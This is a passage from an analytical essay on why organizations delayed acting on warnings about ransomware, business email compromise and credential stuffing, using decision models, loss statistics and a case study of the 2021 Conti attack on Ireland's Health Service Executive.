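The effect of perfect delivery is harder to estimate. If every site owner had behaved like those who opened the report from Stock and colleagues, about 76% of the Git sites would have become safe, but only 36% of the WordPress sites. In the 2018 German trial, 85 to 90% of the people known to have read the message made the repair. All three figures are too high as estimates for all owners, because people who open a stranger's report are keener than average. Better delivery might therefore get most of the remaining sites fixed when the repair takes minutes,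 but for outdated software, even perfect delivery would leave nearly two-thirds of the sites exposed.

Most of what organizations need to protect against ransomware or business email compromise, such as tested offline backups or a new rule for paying suppliers, takes longer than deleting a file. The WordPress result is therefore probably the better guide to how they would act, though it may still be too optimistic. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) explains that a warning has to reach the right party, and that party then needs a reason to act. A letter solves much of the first problem. Whether the recipient has a reason to act depends largely on how much time and money the repair would take and who bears the loss without it.

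## Was it reasonable to wait?

An organization can understand a warning and still have a good reason to wait. Many computer attacks that people warn about never become common, and a company that spends money defending against them has less for other defences. People remember the early warnings about ransomware, business email compromise (BEC) and credential stuffing only because those attacks became common, so the three are a biased sample of the attacks people warned about.

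### Signals, noise and hindsight

In *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), a historian of military intelligence, studied why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. She distinguished signals, the information that pointed to the coming attack, from noise, the mass of information that pointed somewhere else. American officials had signals, but different agencies held different pieces, and nobody at the centre put them together. Other evidence suggested that Japan would move south or into Siberia.

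NHS IT teams faced a small version of this problem before WannaCry, when the two alerts that mattered arrived among dozens of others that are easy to overlook in hindsight.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalled in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced his first research project. The project was about hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once we know it happened. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), he gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence on how the event ended, and for three of those groups the added sentence was false.

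Students who read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. A false report that the Gurkas had won raised the estimate for a Gurka victory from 21% to 38%. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, by about 11 percentage points on average, and the odds roughly doubled. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution than students who thought the Gurkas had won.

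People were mostly unaware of the effect. In later experiments they overestimated how much they would have known without being told the ending, and how much other people had known.

Hindsight therefore makes Robert Slade's doubts about ransomware in 2004 look more foolish than they were. But the bias is limited. Suppose someone who knows about WannaCry thinks an attack like it had a 60% chance of happening in 2017. Halving the odds to correct for hindsight lowers the estimate to 43%. The correction is crude, since the students were judging obscure events from a single paragraph, but 43% would still have been plenty of reason to install a free fix.

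### Warnings that came to nothing

Managers had also seen prominent warnings that did not come true, or not on the forecast scale.

| Year | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The Michelangelo virus would destroy data on as many as 5 million computers on 6 March | Users reported perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 cases |
| Late 1990s | Computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000 | Few serious failures, after repairs costing hundreds of billions of dollars |
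| 2009 | The Conficker worm, already on millions of computers, would do something drastic on 1 April | Infected machines began looking for new instructions, and little else happened that day |
| 2012 | The US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause destruction and deaths | No such attack on the United States in the following ten years |
| 2018 | Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors, would let attackers steal passwords and other secrets | Researchers showed that the attacks worked, but no large criminal campaign using them came to light in the next few years |

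Not all of these were mistakes. The repairs before 2000 prevented some of the failures, and publicity about Michelangelo led people to check their computers. But a successful defence looks much like a false alarm afterwards. Strada and Cimato (2025), in *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, point out that prevented attacks leave no financial trace, and they cite a survey in which 71% of security professionals had difficulty measuring the return on their threat intelligence. A manager who spent money on a warning could seldom prove that the money was well spent.

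Nobody keeps a complete register of warnings about cyber attacks, so we can't calculate what share of them come true. The closest substitute is the public catalogue of software flaws, which includes almost every published flaw. Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues followed about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018, and reported in 2020 that attackers had used about 5% of them. CISA's list of exploited flaws held about 1,500 at the end of 2025, or around 0.5% of the more than 300,000 published by then. That share is probably too low, because CISA lists a flaw only if it has reliable evidence of an attack and a remedy to recommend. The 5% figure also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

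An IT team that treated every published flaw as an emergency would therefore waste most of its effort. But the flaws that attackers do use can be very damaging, so the team needs some way to choose which ones to treat as urgent.

### How much should one warning change a manager's mind?

Suppose 5 in every 100 threats that people warn about become serious. A good source, such as a government agency or an experienced researcher, flags 80% of the serious ones and 20% of the rest.

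| | Becomes serious | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The source flags four of the five serious threats, and a flagged threat is 13 times as likely to become serious as one that isn't flagged. But only 4 of the 23 flagged threats become serious, so a manager who ignored every flag would be right about five times out of six and could easily conclude that the source was useless.

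If sources make their mistakes independently, a second source of the same quality that flags the same threat raises the chance to 46%, and a third raises it to 77%. Warnings often aren't independent. For example, the trade magazine and the law firm both repeated the FBI's $5 billion total for BEC, so they count as one source.

Even a 17% chance may be enough to justify action. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) re-examines Pearl Harbor using a model that updates the probability of an attack as evidence arrives. Blum and Paté-Cornell found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was itself informative, although the Americans misread it. The probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but the consequences were so large that the calculation might still have helped the people in charge. Similarly, a manager who faces a 17% chance of a loss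 should pay for a defence that would prevent it if the defence costs less than about a sixth of the loss, at least if there is nothing to gain by waiting.

The calculation describes forecast warnings better than trend warnings, whose readers already know that the threat is serious.

### How much protection is worth buying?

The best-known answer comes from two professors at the University of Maryland, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Their model concerns a company deciding how much extra to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. It uses four quantities:

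- *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one.
- *v* is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing extra.
- *z* is the extra spending.
- *S(z, v)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after that spending.

Without extra spending, the expected loss is *vL*. The net benefit of spending *z* is the reduction in the expected loss minus the cost:

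net benefit = [*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. A company should therefore keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

The best amount to spend depends on how quickly spending lowers the risk. Gordon and Loeb calculated it for two families of functions, *S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β* and *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1), where *α* and *β* measure how effective the spending is. In both, the best amount never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and is usually much less.

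Some of their own figures show why. In the first of those formulas, with *L* = $400,000, *v* = 0.5, *α* = 0.00001 and *β* = 1, the expected loss is $200,000 before any spending. The best amount to spend is $41,421, or about 21% of that loss. This lowers the expected loss to $141,421 and leaves the company about $17,000 better off. Spending $100,000 would halve the expected loss, but the saving would only equal the amount spent. A security manager could truthfully tell the board that the larger budget would halve the risk, and the board would still be right to refuse it.

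Under the other formula, the company should sometimes spend nothing on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it would cost too much. For the same *L* and *α*, extra spending pays only when *v* is between roughly 10% and 70%. The old scanners in NHS hospitals were nearly too expensive to protect.

The 37% figure is a popular rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and in which the company should spend up to half of the expected loss. When he relaxed one condition slightly, he found cases where the best amount was close to the whole expected loss. Strada and Cimato note that the general conditions guarantee only that a company shouldn't spend more than it expects to lose.

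Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses, so the model doesn't cover a small firm that a single ransomware attack could bankrupt. They assumed that a company can buy protection in small amounts with no fixed cost, and they counted only the company's own losses. Most importantly for judging delay, the model covers a single period, so it gives the right amount to spend but leaves out the option of spending it next year.

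### The value of waiting a year

Gordon and Loeb wrote about that option with William Lucyshyn in 2003, and Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) retell the example in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*. A company can hire security consultants for $1 million, which it can't get back. They will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will know which after one month. If it hires them at once, its expected gain over the year is $440,000. If it waits a month and hires them only if the savings turn out to be high, its expected gain is $600,000, which is $160,000 more, even though it goes unprotected for that month.

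A simpler case shows when this argument fails. A control costs $100,000 and prevents all losses from the time the company buys it. There is a 20% chance that the threat is real, in which case it will cost the company $400,000, including $50,000 in the first year.

If the company buys the control now, it pays $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $80,000, which leaves it $20,000 worse off on average than never buying it. If it waits a year and buys only if the threat proves real, there is a 20% chance that it will spend $100,000 to avoid the remaining $350,000 in losses. This option is worth $50,000 on average, so the company should wait.

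Now suppose that the first-year loss is $2 million and everything else stays the same.

| First-year loss if the threat is real | Value of buying now | Value of waiting a year, then buying if the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | −$20,000 | $50,000 |
| $2 million | $370,000 | $50,000 |

The threat still has only a 20% chance of materializing, but waiting has become a bad mistake. The value of waiting doesn't change with the size of the first-year loss, because a company that waits suffers that loss whatever its size.

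Waiting saves the company the price of the control in the 80% of cases where it proves unnecessary, an average saving of $80,000. In the other 20%, the company bears the first-year loss. The two balance when that loss is $400,000, or four times the price of the control. Of the flagged threats in the earlier table, 4 in 23 become serious, so a manager was right to wait on a warning of that quality only if the first-year loss would be less than about 4.75 times the price of the control.

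The argument for waiting also requires that the money be hard to recover. Gordon and colleagues explain that the option to wait is worth more when the investment is uncertain and the company can't reverse it. A rule that clerks must phone suppliers about new bank details costs little to start, and the company can drop it at any time, so waiting saves almost nothing. A backup is useful even if the company never has a ransomware attack, so waiting to set one up also saves little.

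Most importantly, waiting is reasonable only if the company learns something while it waits. In the 2003 example, the company learns the truth after a month without having to look for it. In practice, a company that can't detect stolen logins can't tell whether a quiet year means that nobody attacked it or that it missed the attacks. Even after it learns that the threat is real, it needs time to buy the defence, which took 23andMe more than three months.

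Companies can also learn from other companies' losses. Gordon and colleagues extended their example to a company in an information-sharing group, where other members' experience lets it predict the consultants' savings with 85% accuracy. The company should now hire them at once if the prediction is favorable, and its expected gain rises to $646,000. The information has to be more than 72% accurate for this to be worthwhile. But every company in the group would prefer that another member suffer the first attack and report it honestly.

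Some evidence suggests that companies behave as the theory predicts. Gordon and colleagues studied breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase and concluded that companies raise their security spending immediately after a major breach. Target, which discovered its breach in December 2013, brought forward a planned investment of about $100 million in chip cards and card readers. This fits a rational policy of waiting for information, but it fits fear of blame equally well, since the same research found that major breaches often led to changes among senior executives. A company that learns a threat is real from its own breach also suffers heavy losses in the process.

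### When somebody else bears the loss

So far this section has considered losses that fall on the company making the decision. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, examined what happens when they fall on someone else. His paper *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud.

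Anderson recalled in *Security Economics* that the lower American spending had puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested it was a case of moral hazard, in which people take less care because others bear the consequences. Varian also observed that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software to protect the machine but wouldn't pay even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon.

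The $100,000 control shows how this distorts a sound calculation. Suppose the company's own first-year loss is still $50,000, but its customers would lose another $2 million in that year. The company's figures don't change, so it still gains by waiting. If the customers' losses counted too, buying now would be worth $380,000 and waiting only $50,000, which makes the company's decision bad for everybody taken together.

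The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little if any thought to harm to others when they decided what to spend on security. That matches the credential stuffing cases, in which customers bore most of the harm. It partly matches ransomware, since an attack on a hospital harms patients, but a company also has a strong reason of its own to avoid losing access to its files.

Losses falling on others explain much less of the slow response to BEC. A company that pays a false invoice usually loses its own money, yet it may not have phoned the supplier to check. The supplier with the hacked mailbox and the bank that sends the transfer have weaker reasons to take care, but the paying company sets its own payment rules.

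### Could managers trust the loss figures?

Both models need an estimate of the loss, and a manager in the 2000s or early 2010s had few good ones. Many estimates came from surveys. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), by two Microsoft researchers, showed how badly a survey can go wrong when a few people account for most of the losses. If one person among 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that adds $50 to the average loss per person, which becomes $10 billion when multiplied by a population of 200 million.

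Errors in such surveys tend to inflate the estimated losses, because a victim can overstate a loss by any amount but nobody can report a loss below zero. If the crime is rare, people who exaggerate may also outnumber real victims. Florêncio and Herley compared this with surveys of sexual behaviour, in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners. The gap almost disappears without the few men who claim very large numbers.

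In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, two of about 5,000 answers would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated loss, roughly tripling it. The Commission discarded both, but smaller exaggerations are harder to spot. Even Gordon and Loeb opened their 2002 article with a survey in which the organizations that gave figures reported losing over $2 million each on average.

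Romanosky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, instead used records of about 12,000 actual incidents, which the company Advisen had compiled for insurers. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), a typical incident cost about $200,000, roughly as much as a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. By comparison, retailers lose 1.3% to theft and other missing stock, according to eWEEK's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches*. Romanosky suggested that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". Bruce Schneier similarly wrote in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

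This is the best evidence in the organizations' favour, and it undercuts the experts who had warned of what RAND called a "digital apocalypse". But it measures costs to the companies, so it leaves out most of what their customers lost. The cost of a typical incident is also a poor guide to the rare ones that cost tens of millions. And the records end too early to include the large, targeted ransomware attacks that began around 2018.

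Later figures are much higher. The *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the research company Cyentia in partnership with CISA, examined public records of incidents from 2008 to 2024. The median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to nearly $3 million, and ransomware costs rose sharply. An organization's yearly chance of an incident almost quadrupled, rising for small and medium-sized companies but falling for the very largest. Some of the increase in losses may come from changes in which incidents become public, since a company can hide a small loss more easily than a large one. Even so, Romanosky's reassuring figure was sound evidence for a manager to rely on in 2016 but no longer was by 2025.

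It was reasonable to distrust estimates of total losses, because companies that sell security products benefit from high estimates and the FBI's growth rates for BEC were misleading. Insurance claims are harder to inflate, because an insurer checks them before it pays. NetDiligence (2025), which analysed more than 10,000 claims, found that ransomware and BEC were the leading causes of loss. Distrust of the totals justified delaying only those defences whose value depended on them.

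### Where waiting was defensible

For ransomware, almost any organization could defend waiting until US-CERT's alert of November 2013. After that, delaying an offline backup was a mistake even by the logic of wait-and-see, because the first attack could stop all work. A hospital could still sensibly spread the replacement of expensive equipment over several years if it isolated the old machines in the meantime.

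Organizations had much less time to install the fix for the flaw that WannaCry used. Updates sometimes break other programs, so an IT team could reasonably spend a few weeks testing the fix after Microsoft released it in March 2017. Waiting was no longer reasonable after mid-April, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published a working tool for exploiting the flaw. WannaCry struck four weeks later.

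Waiting was hardest to justify for BEC. A company that regularly paid foreign suppliers by wire had no good reason to put off the calls to known numbers that the FBI had recommended since August 2015. If such a company had a 1% chance each year of losing $123,000, the average reported loss in 2025, its expected loss would be $1,230 a year. Under Gordon and Loeb's 37% ceiling, it could spend about $450 of that on prevention, enough for about 135 five-minute calls by a clerk who costs $40 an hour. Few companies of modest size have that many suppliers change banks in a year. A school district that paid only local suppliers had a better excuse until 2019, when the FBI's count of wage thefts showed that any employer could be a target.

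Whether it was reasonable to wait on credential stuffing depends on the defence and on whose losses count. A company that required a code at every login might lose customers for good, and that kind of irreversible loss makes waiting valuable. A shop with little to steal could defend keeping the code optional until about 2021, when Google began to turn on a second login step for its users by default. But it had no similar reason to delay checking passwords against known leaks once a free service made that easy in 2017. No company could defend inaction once it had a list of its own customers' compromised accounts, as Dunkin' did in 2015.

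None of this helps 23andMe's customers. They can't change their DNA after a criminal has advertised their ancestry, so for them the first loss was permanent. They also had no say in whether the company waited.

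## What stops a believed warning from becoming action inside an organization?

An organization can accept a warning, have no good reason to wait and still do very little. Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides public health services, had listed cyber-security as a "high" risk on its corporate risk register since early 2019. By the spring of 2021 it rated the risk "likely", which meant a 75% probability on its scale. On 14 May 2021 criminals used Conti ransomware to encrypt much of the HSE's network.

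At 75%, by the earlier calculation on the value of waiting, postponing a defence for a year is worthwhile only if the first-year loss would be less than a third of the defence's price. But 75% was a category on a form, and nobody at the HSE seems to have treated it as a forecast to plan around.

The fullest account is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned. PwC interviewed more than 190 people and read over 2,500 documents and records, but relied on another company's forensic work to reconstruct what the attackers did.

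The HSE's managers estimated that the attack had encrypted 80% of their systems. On the first morning, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services, and staff went back to pen and paper. One surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was when that patient had already had the operation. The government refused to pay, but six days after the attack the criminals posted a working decryption key. Even with the key, recovery took four months. The HSE had copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time, although US-CERT had recommended offline backups seven and a half years before the attack. Without the key, it would probably have lost data for good.

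### What the HSE already knew

The HSE's staff knew about most of the weaknesses that the attackers used. More than 30,000 of its computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in January 2020. The HSE still used Windows 7 partly because the national medical imaging system needed an upgrade before it would run on anything newer. Hospitals and the HSE's offices shared one largely undivided network, so an intruder in one place could move freely to others. PwC later found serious gaps in 25 of the 28 controls it considers most effective against ransomware.

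Senior people had heard about many of these problems. A board committee reviewed the risk with managers in September 2020 and received a revised plan, but many of its actions weren't due until after the attack, and those already finished made no real difference. In November 2020 the full board saw a presentation on the HSE's security weaknesses. PwC contradicts itself about how clearly the presentation dealt with ransomware, reporting in one place that the board heard about the growing ransomware risk and in another that nobody connected the weaknesses with a widespread attack. Overall, it concludes that managers never fully explained to the board how exposed the HSE was. The risk's rating on the register was the same before and after the briefing.

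Nobody was in charge of fixing the problems. The HSE had no chief information security officer, who would normally run security in an organization of its size. Its chief information officer had been an interim appointment since the end of 2018 and had little practical power over the hospitals on the network. Many of those are "voluntary" hospitals, which are state-funded but independently owned, and the HSE couldn't order them to meet a security standard. England's health service had a similar gap before WannaCry. Its national bodies sent alerts but didn't check whether hospitals had acted on them.

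About 15 people, two of them students, worked in security roles for an organization with 130,000 staff. Most had a background in general IT. One employee told PwC that "security is not in my job description but I do it part time".

### Eight weeks of alerts

On 18 March 2021 an HSE employee opened a malicious Excel file sent by email. The attackers then had access for eight weeks, and their tools set off alerts several times. One of the tools was Cobalt Strike, a security-testing program that ransomware groups commonly misuse.

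| Date in 2021 | Alert | Who dealt with it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | HSE antivirus software detects Cobalt Strike and a password-stealing tool on the first infected computer | Nobody investigated | The software was set to record threats, not block them |
| 7 May | The same software detects Cobalt Strike on six servers | Nobody until the HSE's security supplier raised it on 12 May | Nothing for five days |
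| 10 May | Antivirus software at "Hospital C" detects Cobalt Strike on two systems | The hospital and its own supplier | The supplier called the risk low, and the hospital did not investigate |
| 12 May | The HSE's supplier emails about two servers | The HSE's security operations team | Ran antivirus scans |
| 12 May, late evening | "Hospital A" reports a break-in that seems to come from the HSE | The HSE's central IT office | Decided that the hospital was the source |
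| 13 May | The supplier emails about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The HSE's security operations team | Asked colleagues to restart the servers |

Hospital A sent its emails shortly before midnight, about 25 hours before the encryption began. One had the subject line "Recognise these addresses??" and was about two internet addresses that turned out to belong to HSE servers. At 12:47 the next day, an HSE employee wrote that the HSE was "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way around".

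After that, the HSE didn't call an outside investigator or the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's security agency. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* attributes this to the mistake about the source, while PwC says only that it came after the mistake. The HSE already had a contract with a critical incident response company and didn't use it. 23andMe had likewise left a feature it was paying for switched off.

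### Four explanations

The British sociologist Barry Turner developed one of the earliest theories of why organizations miss warnings. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared the official inquiries into three British accidents, including the 1966 collapse of a coal tip onto a school at Aberfan. He extended the work in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). Turner argued that a disaster has an "incubation period", in which events that contradict people's beliefs about their safety pile up without anyone noticing or understanding them. The information usually exists, but it is split between organizations. Insiders also tend to dismiss complaints from outsiders, and a familiar problem can distract them from the dangerous one.

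Turner's theory fits the last week closely. The supplier's first email and the hospital's warning reached the HSE on the same day, and nobody connected them. HSE staff also took an outsider's warning as evidence that the outsider was the problem. The theory fits the previous two years much less well, because the weaknesses were by then on the risk register and in a board presentation. PwC's simpler explanation for the last week is that staff lacked the expertise to understand the alerts and had no procedure to follow. That would explain why they underestimated the threat, while Turner's theory helps to explain why they blamed the hospital.

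In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its seven crew. Engineers had found on earlier flights that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and approved more flights, and each approval made the next easier to justify. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She stressed that the engineers had mostly followed the rules. If her theory is right, there should be a series of decisions in which people examined a known fault and accepted it.

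The HSE's unchanging risk rating resembles such a trail, as does its long reliance on Windows 7. PwC also wrote that crises had become normal at the HSE, but it meant that staff who had coped with storms, strikes and COVID-19 had become overconfident about coping with the next emergency. Their plans assumed that the computers would keep working. Applying Vaughan's theory to the ignored alerts would require evidence that staff had seen similar alerts before and that no harm had followed. Malicious emails had infected other HSE computers since November 2020, apparently without leading to the later attack. But PwC found no sign that the HSE had noticed them, so there is no evidence that staff had got used to them. Vaughan's theory has the least support of the four in the Irish case.

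Managers can attend to only a few things at once. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), the management scholar William Ocasio argued that the issues they attend to depend heavily on the meetings, reports and procedures that bring issues to them. The same manager may therefore act on a problem in one setting and overlook it in another. If Ocasio is right, a problem with no regular meeting and no owner will stall, even if everybody agrees that it matters.

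The HSE closed an information security board in 2013. It later set up a security forum in its IT office, but shut that down before August 2019 without replacing it. Separate board committees oversaw cyber-security, plans for keeping services running, and incidents. The most senior security specialist, who would normally have reviewed the HSE's essential systems, was instead checking the security of the new COVID-19 vaccination system.

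That reassignment may well have been the right choice. The vaccination system ran separately in the cloud, and the HSE had to take it offline for only a few hours. Managers with limited attention always neglect something, so a neglected problem doesn't prove that they chose badly. Ocasio's theory also has trouble explaining the risk register, a regular channel that brought cyber-security to a board committee every quarter but conveyed little more than a score.

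In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins define a predictable surprise as an event that catches people unprepared although they had all the information they needed to expect it. In a typical case, leaders know that a problem exists and is getting worse, but fixing it would cost money now for an uncertain benefit later, and nobody gets much credit for preventing a disaster. A small group may also gain from leaving the problem alone.

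The years before the attack fit most of this description. PwC expected the repairs to cost several times what the HSE was spending each year on IT and on keeping services running. In 2021 the HSE's IT budget was about €200 million, less than 1% of its nearly €22 billion total. Many of PwC's interviewees complained that money went to new projects and features instead of maintenance. But PwC's review identifies no group that benefited from the neglect, and if managers never fully explained the danger, the board lacked some of the information the definition requires. The theory also explains little about 13 May, when calling the incident response company would have cost very little compared with the attack.

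The HSE seems to have failed twice, for different reasons. For years its leaders knew about the weaknesses but provided little money to fix them and made no one responsible for them. Bazerman and Watkins explain this failure best, with help from Ocasio. In the last week before the attack, staff received specific alerts and didn't understand them. Of the seven steps from warning to action, the long-standing warnings mostly stopped at funding, and the final alerts stopped at belief.

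### Asking for the money

One HSE employee told PwC that asking for new security tools or changes in procedure was a "war of attrition". After the forum closed, IT staff who found a problem had no committee with the power to make decisions and set priorities. PwC recommended that a new board committee make sure government funding requests clearly explain the risk of not investing. Some requests did succeed. Shortly before the attack, the HSE got approval to hire 300 more IT staff, which would have nearly doubled its team of about 350. The approval came too late to affect the outcome, but it suggests that senior leaders were listening to at least some requests.

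Studies of other organizations suggest that disagreement between security managers and their superiors is only part of the difficulty. Tyler Moore, Scott Dynes and Frederick Chang interviewed about 40 security executives for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015). Most reported that senior management supported them. The executives seldom justified spending by calculating a financial return, and relied more on published frameworks, which list good practices an organization can measure itself against. A framework score shows a board how far its organization is behind others, but not how much it would lose in an attack. The HSE's board had seen such a score in November 2020.

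Security managers also want more money than boards think they need, but the gap is smaller than the managers' complaints suggest. *The CISO Report* (2025), a survey by the software company Splunk of 500 security chiefs and 100 board members, found that 29% of the security chiefs and 41% of the board members thought their security budgets were adequate. Splunk sells security products, so it benefits from the impression that budgets are too small. Still, most of the board members didn't call the budget adequate, even though boards control budgets. Many of them may already believe the warning but rank other spending higher.

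The share of British businesses with a board member responsible for cyber-security fell from 38% in 2021 to 27% in 2025, according to the government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey*. Most British businesses are very small, so these figures are weak evidence about large organizations. The fall is still surprising, because ransomware was often in the news during those years.

These surveys record what people say about budgets, so they don't show which arguments got money approved. A security manager whose budget request was rejected may not know why.

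### Would these theories fit any failure?

Every large organization has postponed repairs, crowded agendas and unanswered emails, so researchers who work backwards from a disaster will find them and can fit them to the pattern of an incubation period or a predictable surprise. Turner and Vaughan both worked largely from official inquiries, whose witnesses and authors knew the outcome, as did PwC's interviewees. Hindsight bias may have affected all of these accounts.

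The theories also overlap so much that one fact can support several of them. The unchanged risk rating could show that the HSE had come to accept a danger (Vaughan), that a quarterly form had drawn too little attention (Ocasio) or that the board preferred to put off the cost (Bazerman and Watkins). The review contains no record of what board members thought when they saw the rating, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

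If a theory explains the failure, the conditions it describes should be less common in organizations that escaped. Evidence from England is discouraging on this point, since WannaCry didn't infect most of the NHS trusts that had failed an inspection. PwC also warned that many other organizations had the HSE's weaknesses, and many had no plan for losing all their computers.

But the HSE was probably worse than most. PwC placed it at the "initial" level, equivalent to 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, whereas similar organizations PwC had reviewed scored between 2.6 and 2.95. PwC doesn't name those organizations or explain how it chose them.

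### Four organizations and one attacker

A better test is to compare organizations that faced the same attacker in the same week. The attackers who got into the HSE and its hospitals also got into Ireland's Department of Health, a separate body.

| Organization | What alerted it | Whom it called | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Its antivirus software deleted malicious programs on 11 May | An incident response company, on 12 May | No ransomware ran, though the attackers had opened files |
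| Department of Health | A call from its security supplier on 13 May | The National Cyber Security Centre and an incident response company | Blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of its systems |
| Hospital C | Its antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on 10 May | Its usual security supplier | Ransomware ran |
| HSE | Its own software, its supplier and Hospital A | Nobody new | Ransomware ran across its network |

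PwC refers to the hospitals by letter, but a timeline in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, identifies the one that alerted the HSE as Beaumont Hospital. Beaumont reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts, tightened its firewall and used security software it already had. The Department of Health had to install new detection software on most of its machines within hours. PwC concluded that a similar response by the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption.

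Both organizations that stopped the ransomware treated the alerts as a possible break-in and brought in specialist investigators. Hospital C also asked for advice, two days before Hospital A did. Its supplier answered that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but the software had failed to isolate the malicious files. A manager at Hospital C who accepted that answer was following expert advice, so none of the four theories is needed to explain this failure.

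The comparison is limited because it covers only four organizations, and PwC didn't examine the Department of Health's defences or assess how well each hospital had prepared. The HSE's network was also far larger and harder to search, and changing every password in a day might have been impossible. But the network's size can't explain why the HSE didn't phone the incident response company.

Differences in preparation before the alerts probably mattered. Hospital A had found a way to run the national imaging system on Windows 10 while much of the health service was still waiting for the official upgrade, so it had staff who could solve problems without central help. NHS Digital had seen the same pattern before WannaCry.

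Even so, Hospital A had missed a warning of its own. The attackers probably got in through a flaw that was rated 10 out of 10 for severity and already had a widely publicized fix.

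## What finally made organizations act?

Many organizations eventually adopted MFA, offline backups and payment checks, often years after the first official advice. Something besides advice usually pushed them to act: an attack on the organization itself, an insurer's demand, a software company's change of settings, or a new legal duty. Some of these pressures worked even on managers who had never believed the warnings.

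### An attack of their own

After an attack, managers no longer have to judge whether the threat is real or applies to organizations like theirs. 23andMe began requiring a second login step within six weeks of finding its customers' data for sale. The nine companies in the SEC's 2018 report all tightened their payment procedures after discovering the fraud. Both examples come from regulators' reports, though, and being under investigation also gives a company reason to act quickly.

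An attack also teaches less than one might expect. WannaCry infected two English hospital trusts that other malicious software had disrupted only months before.

### Insurers

Cyber insurers pay part of the cost of an attack, so their own costs rose as ransomware grew. Some left the market, and the rest raised their prices. Workplace Privacy Report (2022), a legal blog, cited the broker Marsh's figure that the average US price for $1 million of cover rose 174% in the year to September 2021.

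Insurers also began to set conditions, and nearly all cyber insurers began requiring MFA in 2021, according to RPS, an American insurance broker. Many refused to issue or renew a policy without it, while others limited what they would pay after a ransomware attack. Insurance Journal's *SMBs Are Struggling to Get Cyber Insurance* (2022) reported that insurers also wanted software that detects intruders on individual machines, and had rewritten their application forms to ask how ready a company was for ransomware.

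An IT manager who had failed for years to get money for MFA could now tell the board that the company would lose its insurance on a particular date. Insurers also did some of the checking that England's health authorities had not done before WannaCry. Some scan a customer's network from outside, much as an attacker would. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, describes an airport that Allianz refused to cover because it had no MFA for remote access, managed its backups poorly and had little control over its suppliers.

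The evidence that insurers changed organizations' behaviour comes mostly from surveys by companies that sell security products. The Geneva Association cites one by Delinea, in which 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them, and one by Sophos, in which 76% had spent more on security to apply. These surveys provide little information about companies that gave up on insurance, and buying a product doesn't guarantee fewer attacks. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, a 2023 study by the London defence and security think tank RUSI, concluded that the effect on the number and severity of ransomware attacks "remains to be seen", and pointed out that few organizations had cyber insurance.

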